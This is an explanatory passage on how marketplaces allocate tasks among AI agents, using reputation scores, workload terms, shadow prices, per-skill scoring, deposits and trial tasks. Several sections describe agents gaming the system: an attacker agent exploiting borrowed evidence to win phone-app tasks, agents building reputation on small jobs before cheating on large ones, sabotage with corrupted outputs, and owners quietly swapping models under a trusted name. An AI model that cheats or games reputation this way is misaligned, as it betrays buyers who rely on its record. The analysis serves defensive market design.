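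A few agents with favorable starting capabilities did most of the early work, but later work was spread more evenly. The standard deviation of the agents' loads fell from 1.22 tasks to 0.76, even though the average load rose from 2.1 tasks to 2.9.

The workload term is a likelier cause than the evolving reputations that Qi and colleagues credit, because the reputations hardly differed. After 50 rounds, the highest was 0.56 and the lowest 0.43. If reputation and workload had equal weights, one extra task would lower an agent's score nearly eight times as much as a drop from the highest reputation to the lowest. Agents also became choosier, bidding on 92% of tasks in the first round and 55% by round 40.

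The success rate rose from 80% to 94% over the run. The simulator made agents more likely to fail when they were busy, so spreading the work was bound to help. The researchers tested no other allocation rule. They also give inconsistent figures for average delay (1.42 steps in a table, 0.99 rounds in the text).

The weights in both of these rules are fixed in advance. The router in *Symphony-Coord* (Guan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) learns its weights from results. It shortlists three agents by match to the task, past success and recent reliability. It then predicts a reward for each from match, load, latency, reputation and availability, and adds a bonus if the prediction is uncertain, so that agents that have rarely been tried get some work. The agent with the highest total does the task, and the router uses the outcome to adjust the weights.

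Their tests include a comparison close to the one DART lacks. On 100 medical questions, choosing an agent at random gave 52% correct answers and taking turns gave 48%. A shortlist with a fixed first choice gave 74%, and a shortlist with learning gave 79%. The full system, which also splits questions into subtasks, reached 86%. Random choice resembles first-come-first-served when agents are equally fast, so selection clearly improved quality here. The five-point difference between the two shortlist rules could be luck.

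The experiments hardly tested the router's response to load. During training, its uncertainty about the weight on match fell by 61%, but its uncertainty about the weight on load didn't fall at all, because load barely changed. Work also became concentrated. On a mixed set of tasks, one of the five agents supplied 82% of the plans the system used and two supplied none, a Gini coefficient of 0.70. This concentration could cause delays in a busy market, especially since the shortlist is chosen without regard to load and might consist of three agents with long queues.

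### A price for a proven agent's time

A rule that subtracts for an agent's queue still does not account for the chance that a trusted agent given an easy task may be unavailable when a harder one arrives. Johari and colleagues address a similar problem by assigning shadow prices to scarce types of job. The platform subtracts these prices when it compares possible matches, but nobody pays them.

Suppose a platform has ten experts, ten novices, 15 easy jobs and plenty of hard ones. Experts succeed on 90% of easy jobs and 80% of hard ones, while novices succeed on 80% and 20%. One more easy job would let an expert switch from a hard job, adding 0.1 expected successes, so an easy job has a scarcity value of 0.1. After subtracting that value, an expert is worth 0.8 on either kind of job, while a novice is worth 0.7 on an easy job and 0.2 on a hard one, so novices should do easy jobs.

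Ties like this are normal in the model, and the platform has to break them carefully. If it sent every expert to an easy job, 20 workers would compete for 15 jobs.

The prices also show how much testing a new worker needs. The platform should demand much stronger evidence before it calls someone an expert than before it calls someone a novice, because a novice mistaken for an expert will repeatedly fail at hard jobs. Mistaking an expert for a novice does little harm here, since some experts do easy jobs anyway. When learning about a worker conflicts with earning, the average loss per job shrinks roughly in proportion to log(N)/N, where N is the number of jobs a worker does before leaving, so the loss is nearly seven times smaller at 1,000 jobs than at 100.

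The same reasoning can put a price on a scarce worker's time, although Johari and colleagues don't make this extension. Suppose that of the six tasks posted each hour in the ten-agent market, one is critical and five are routine. A success is worth 1. A failure on a critical task does damage of 10, and a failure on a routine task does none. The average values are then:

| | Routine task | Critical task |
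|---|---|---|
| Trusted agent | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| Ordinary agent | 0.80 | −1.20 |

Only trusted agents should do critical tasks. With one critical task an hour, an extra hour of a trusted agent's time would go to a routine task and add 0.15. With more than three critical tasks an hour, it would go to another critical task and add 0.45. Subtracting that 0.45 from the value of a routine task done by a trusted agent leaves 0.50, so all routine work should then go to ordinary agents.

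The model of Johari and colleagues has no queues or deadlines, and it assumes that the platform knows how well each type of worker does each type of job. It also assumes that workers don't behave strategically, although an open marketplace has to deal with agents whose owners do.

### Separate scores for each skill

A filter that uses one overall score admits the same few agents for every task. Scoring each skill separately lets different agents qualify for different work, which uses more of the market's capacity and shortens queues.

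Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, measured how choosing agents by app affects quality, using published results for 14 agents on tasks in simulated phone, payment, music and other apps. Giving every task to the best agent overall produced an average score of 0.743. Choosing the best agent for each app raised it to 0.784. On a harder set of tasks, the gain was only 0.010.

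Even the larger gain may be partly luck, because the same results were used both to choose the agents and to score them. The gain was largest (0.06 to 0.09) in subsets with 9 to 12 results per agent and skill, and smallest in the set with about 48. Choosing agents that had been lucky would produce this pattern, but Xia and Wang attribute it to how closely related the skills are in each set.

Separate scores also make newcomer lockout worse, since an agent that needs three successes to pass one threshold needs 21 to pass it in seven skills. One remedy is to borrow evidence from related skills:

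estimate = (direct successes + β × related successes) / (direct tasks + β × related tasks)

With β = 0.1, ten related tasks count as much as one direct task. In a simulation with one direct result per skill, using results from related tasks as well cut the loss from choosing the wrong agent by about 40%.

An attacker can exploit this by adding an agent that has one success with the note-taking app and no record with the phone app. The agent's estimate for phone tasks is (0.1 × 1)/(0.1 × 1) = 1, a perfect score. Lowering β, which is 0.1 here, doesn't help because it cancels out. When Xia and Wang added such an agent to the real records, it won the phone tasks, and the loss rose from 0 to 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1.

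The defense that worked was to stop borrowing results from other skills for any agent without a direct result in the skill being judged. This probably locks honest agents out of new skills again. An attacker can also get around it by failing one phone task, which gives it a direct result, and then completing 64 note-taking tasks.

Adding a starting score, as the Beta formula does, should also help. With W = 2 and a = 0.5, an agent with no direct results would need 30 successes in the related skill to reach a threshold of 0.8. That would take an attacker substantial work, but an honest newcomer could still qualify.

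### Small or supervised first tasks

A marketplace can also let new agents start with small tasks and raise the size limit as they succeed. This mainly keeps newcomers from being locked out. It also adds some capacity, because newcomers take routine work that would otherwise occupy proven agents.

Supervision allows larger first tasks but takes a supervisor's time. If a trusted agent spends 15 minutes checking each of a newcomer's three trial tasks, the market produces 0.7 fewer good results when trusted agents are fully booked. Automatic checks take less of that time where they work. In the DART sabotage test, they stopped 99.3% of corrupted outputs from reaching later steps, but that test used tasks whose outcomes a program could verify.

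An agent can abuse a reputation system by behaving well on small tasks and then cheating on a large one. Gatta and colleagues point out that a good reputation makes cheating more tempting, because it attracts more valuable work. In their model, an agent compares what it could gain by cheating once with the future income it would lose.

For example, suppose an agent makes $1 profit per task, and starting again under a new name would cost it $5 in fees and the profit from ten tasks. Cheating would cost it $15, so it would gain by cheating on any job where it could take more than that. A marketplace could assign each agent only jobs below its limit, but large jobs would then wait for the few agents with the most to lose.

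### Collateral

Collateral is money that an agent deposits and loses if it cheats or fails. Like the refundable guarantee in TruthMarketTwin, it requires no work history, so it addresses lockout directly. In the example above, a deposit of $35 would make cheating unprofitable on a job where the agent could take $50.

Deposits can also limit capacity. Suppose each task takes an hour, the buyer takes another five hours to evaluate it, and a $50 deposit is held throughout. An agent that does one task an hour needs $300 in deposits. With only $100, it can do one task every three hours, however much computing power it has. Collateral can therefore exclude capable agents with little cash, and slow evaluation makes this worse.

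Like the refundable guarantee, collateral depends on fair judgments of disputed work. Gatta and colleagues warn that larger deposits raise the cost of honest work and can affect how hard an agent works. DART records deposits and penalties, but Kumal and colleagues didn't test how large a deposit should be.

### When the agent behind a score changes

All of these rules assume that an agent's past performance helps buyers predict how it will do on its next task. That assumption can fail if the owner can change the agent or abandon its name. Gatta and colleagues argue that reputation disciplines an agent only when losing its identity is expensive. Permanent exclusion from DART, for instance, applies only to a registered identity, and in an open market a saboteur's owner could register a new one.

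An agent's reputation score can become misleading if the agent changes models but keeps its name. If an agent with 95 successes and 5 failures switches to a cheaper model that succeeds half the time, its Beta score starts at 0.94 and takes 48 tasks on average to fall to 0.8. By then, about 24 buyers have received bad work.

A score that moves a tenth of the way toward each new result would reach that point in about four tasks, but it would also drop a good agent below 0.8 after two failures in a row. Keeping a separate record for each version of the model would be more precise, if owners reported every change.

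Guan and colleagues tested how much damage an outdated record can do. They simulated five agents using response times and failure rates from real calls, then made a strong agent suddenly worse.

| Way of choosing an agent | Acceptable service before the change | Acceptable service after |
|---|---|---|
| Router that keeps learning | 89.3% | 83.7% |
| Router that stopped learning | 89.7% | 17.0% |
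| Random choice | 53.0% | 40.7% |

The router that stopped learning did much worse than random choice because it kept sending work to the agent whose performance had declined, while the router that kept learning recovered after 69 tasks. An outdated score can therefore be worse than no score, and it is most harmful when a rule concentrates work on the agents that used to be best.

### A combined rule in the ten-agent market

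The following rule for the ten-agent market combines several of these ideas, with one critical and five routine tasks an hour as before:

1. A critical task goes only to an agent with a Beta score of at least 0.92. If all such agents are busy, it waits for the next one to become free, ahead of any routine work.
2. A routine task goes to the highest-scored agent that is free, with no minimum score.
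3. One routine task in ten goes to an agent with fewer than three results. The agent pays a small deposit, which it gets back if it delivers acceptable work.

The threshold of 0.92 is based on the damage from a failure. If a critical failure does damage of 10, an agent must succeed more than 91% of the time for the task to be worth doing. A newcomer from the same mix as the existing agents has an expected success rate above that level after 11 successes in a row, which give it a score of 12/13, or 0.923.

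The table below compares the rules, ignoring random delays and the trial tasks. The threshold row assumes that the market drops tasks it can't finish on time.

| Rule | Good results per hour | Critical failures per hour | Value per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-come-first-served | 5.07 | 0.155 | 3.52 |
| Threshold of 0.8 for every task | 2.85 | 0.025 | 2.60 |
| Highest-rated free agent | 5.25 | 0.125 | 4.00 |
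| Combined rule | 5.25 | 0.050 | 4.75 |

The combined rule produces as many good results as giving each task to the best free agent, but it keeps ordinary agents away from the tasks where they do harm. The threshold leads to even fewer critical failures, but only because it leaves half the critical tasks undone.

With random arrivals and working times, about 92% of critical tasks and 95% of routine ones finish within three hours. If late results are worth nothing, the combined rule produces about 4.4 units of value an hour, compared with about 3.3 for first-come-first-served.

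The market could also keep one trusted agent free for critical tasks. This would raise the share of critical tasks finished on time only from 92% to 94%, while ordinary agents would take over about half a routine task an hour from trusted ones. Keeping an agent free is worthwhile only if a timely critical result is worth more than about four routine ones.

The rule becomes less effective as critical work increases. If two of the six tasks each hour are critical, their on-time share falls to 83%. At three an hour, the trusted agents have no spare capacity and the queue keeps growing, as it does under a simple filter.

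A lone newcomer gets its three trial tasks in about six hours. If it succeeds at all three, its score of 0.80 puts it just ahead of the ordinary agents, so it starts to get routine work regularly and could qualify for critical tasks within a day. About 57% of newcomers with a true success rate of 95% would qualify for critical tasks without a failure, compared with 9% of those with a rate of 80%. The trials reduce output by almost nothing if newcomers are as good as the existing agents. If every trial failed, the market would lose about 0.4 good results an hour.

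Current reputation records are too short for the strict part of this rule. An agent with seven successes and no failures scores only 0.89, and the rated agents that Xiong and colleagues examined had fewer than seven ratings on average. Until agents have longer records, a marketplace would have to choose agents for critical tasks by other means, such as audits or large deposits.
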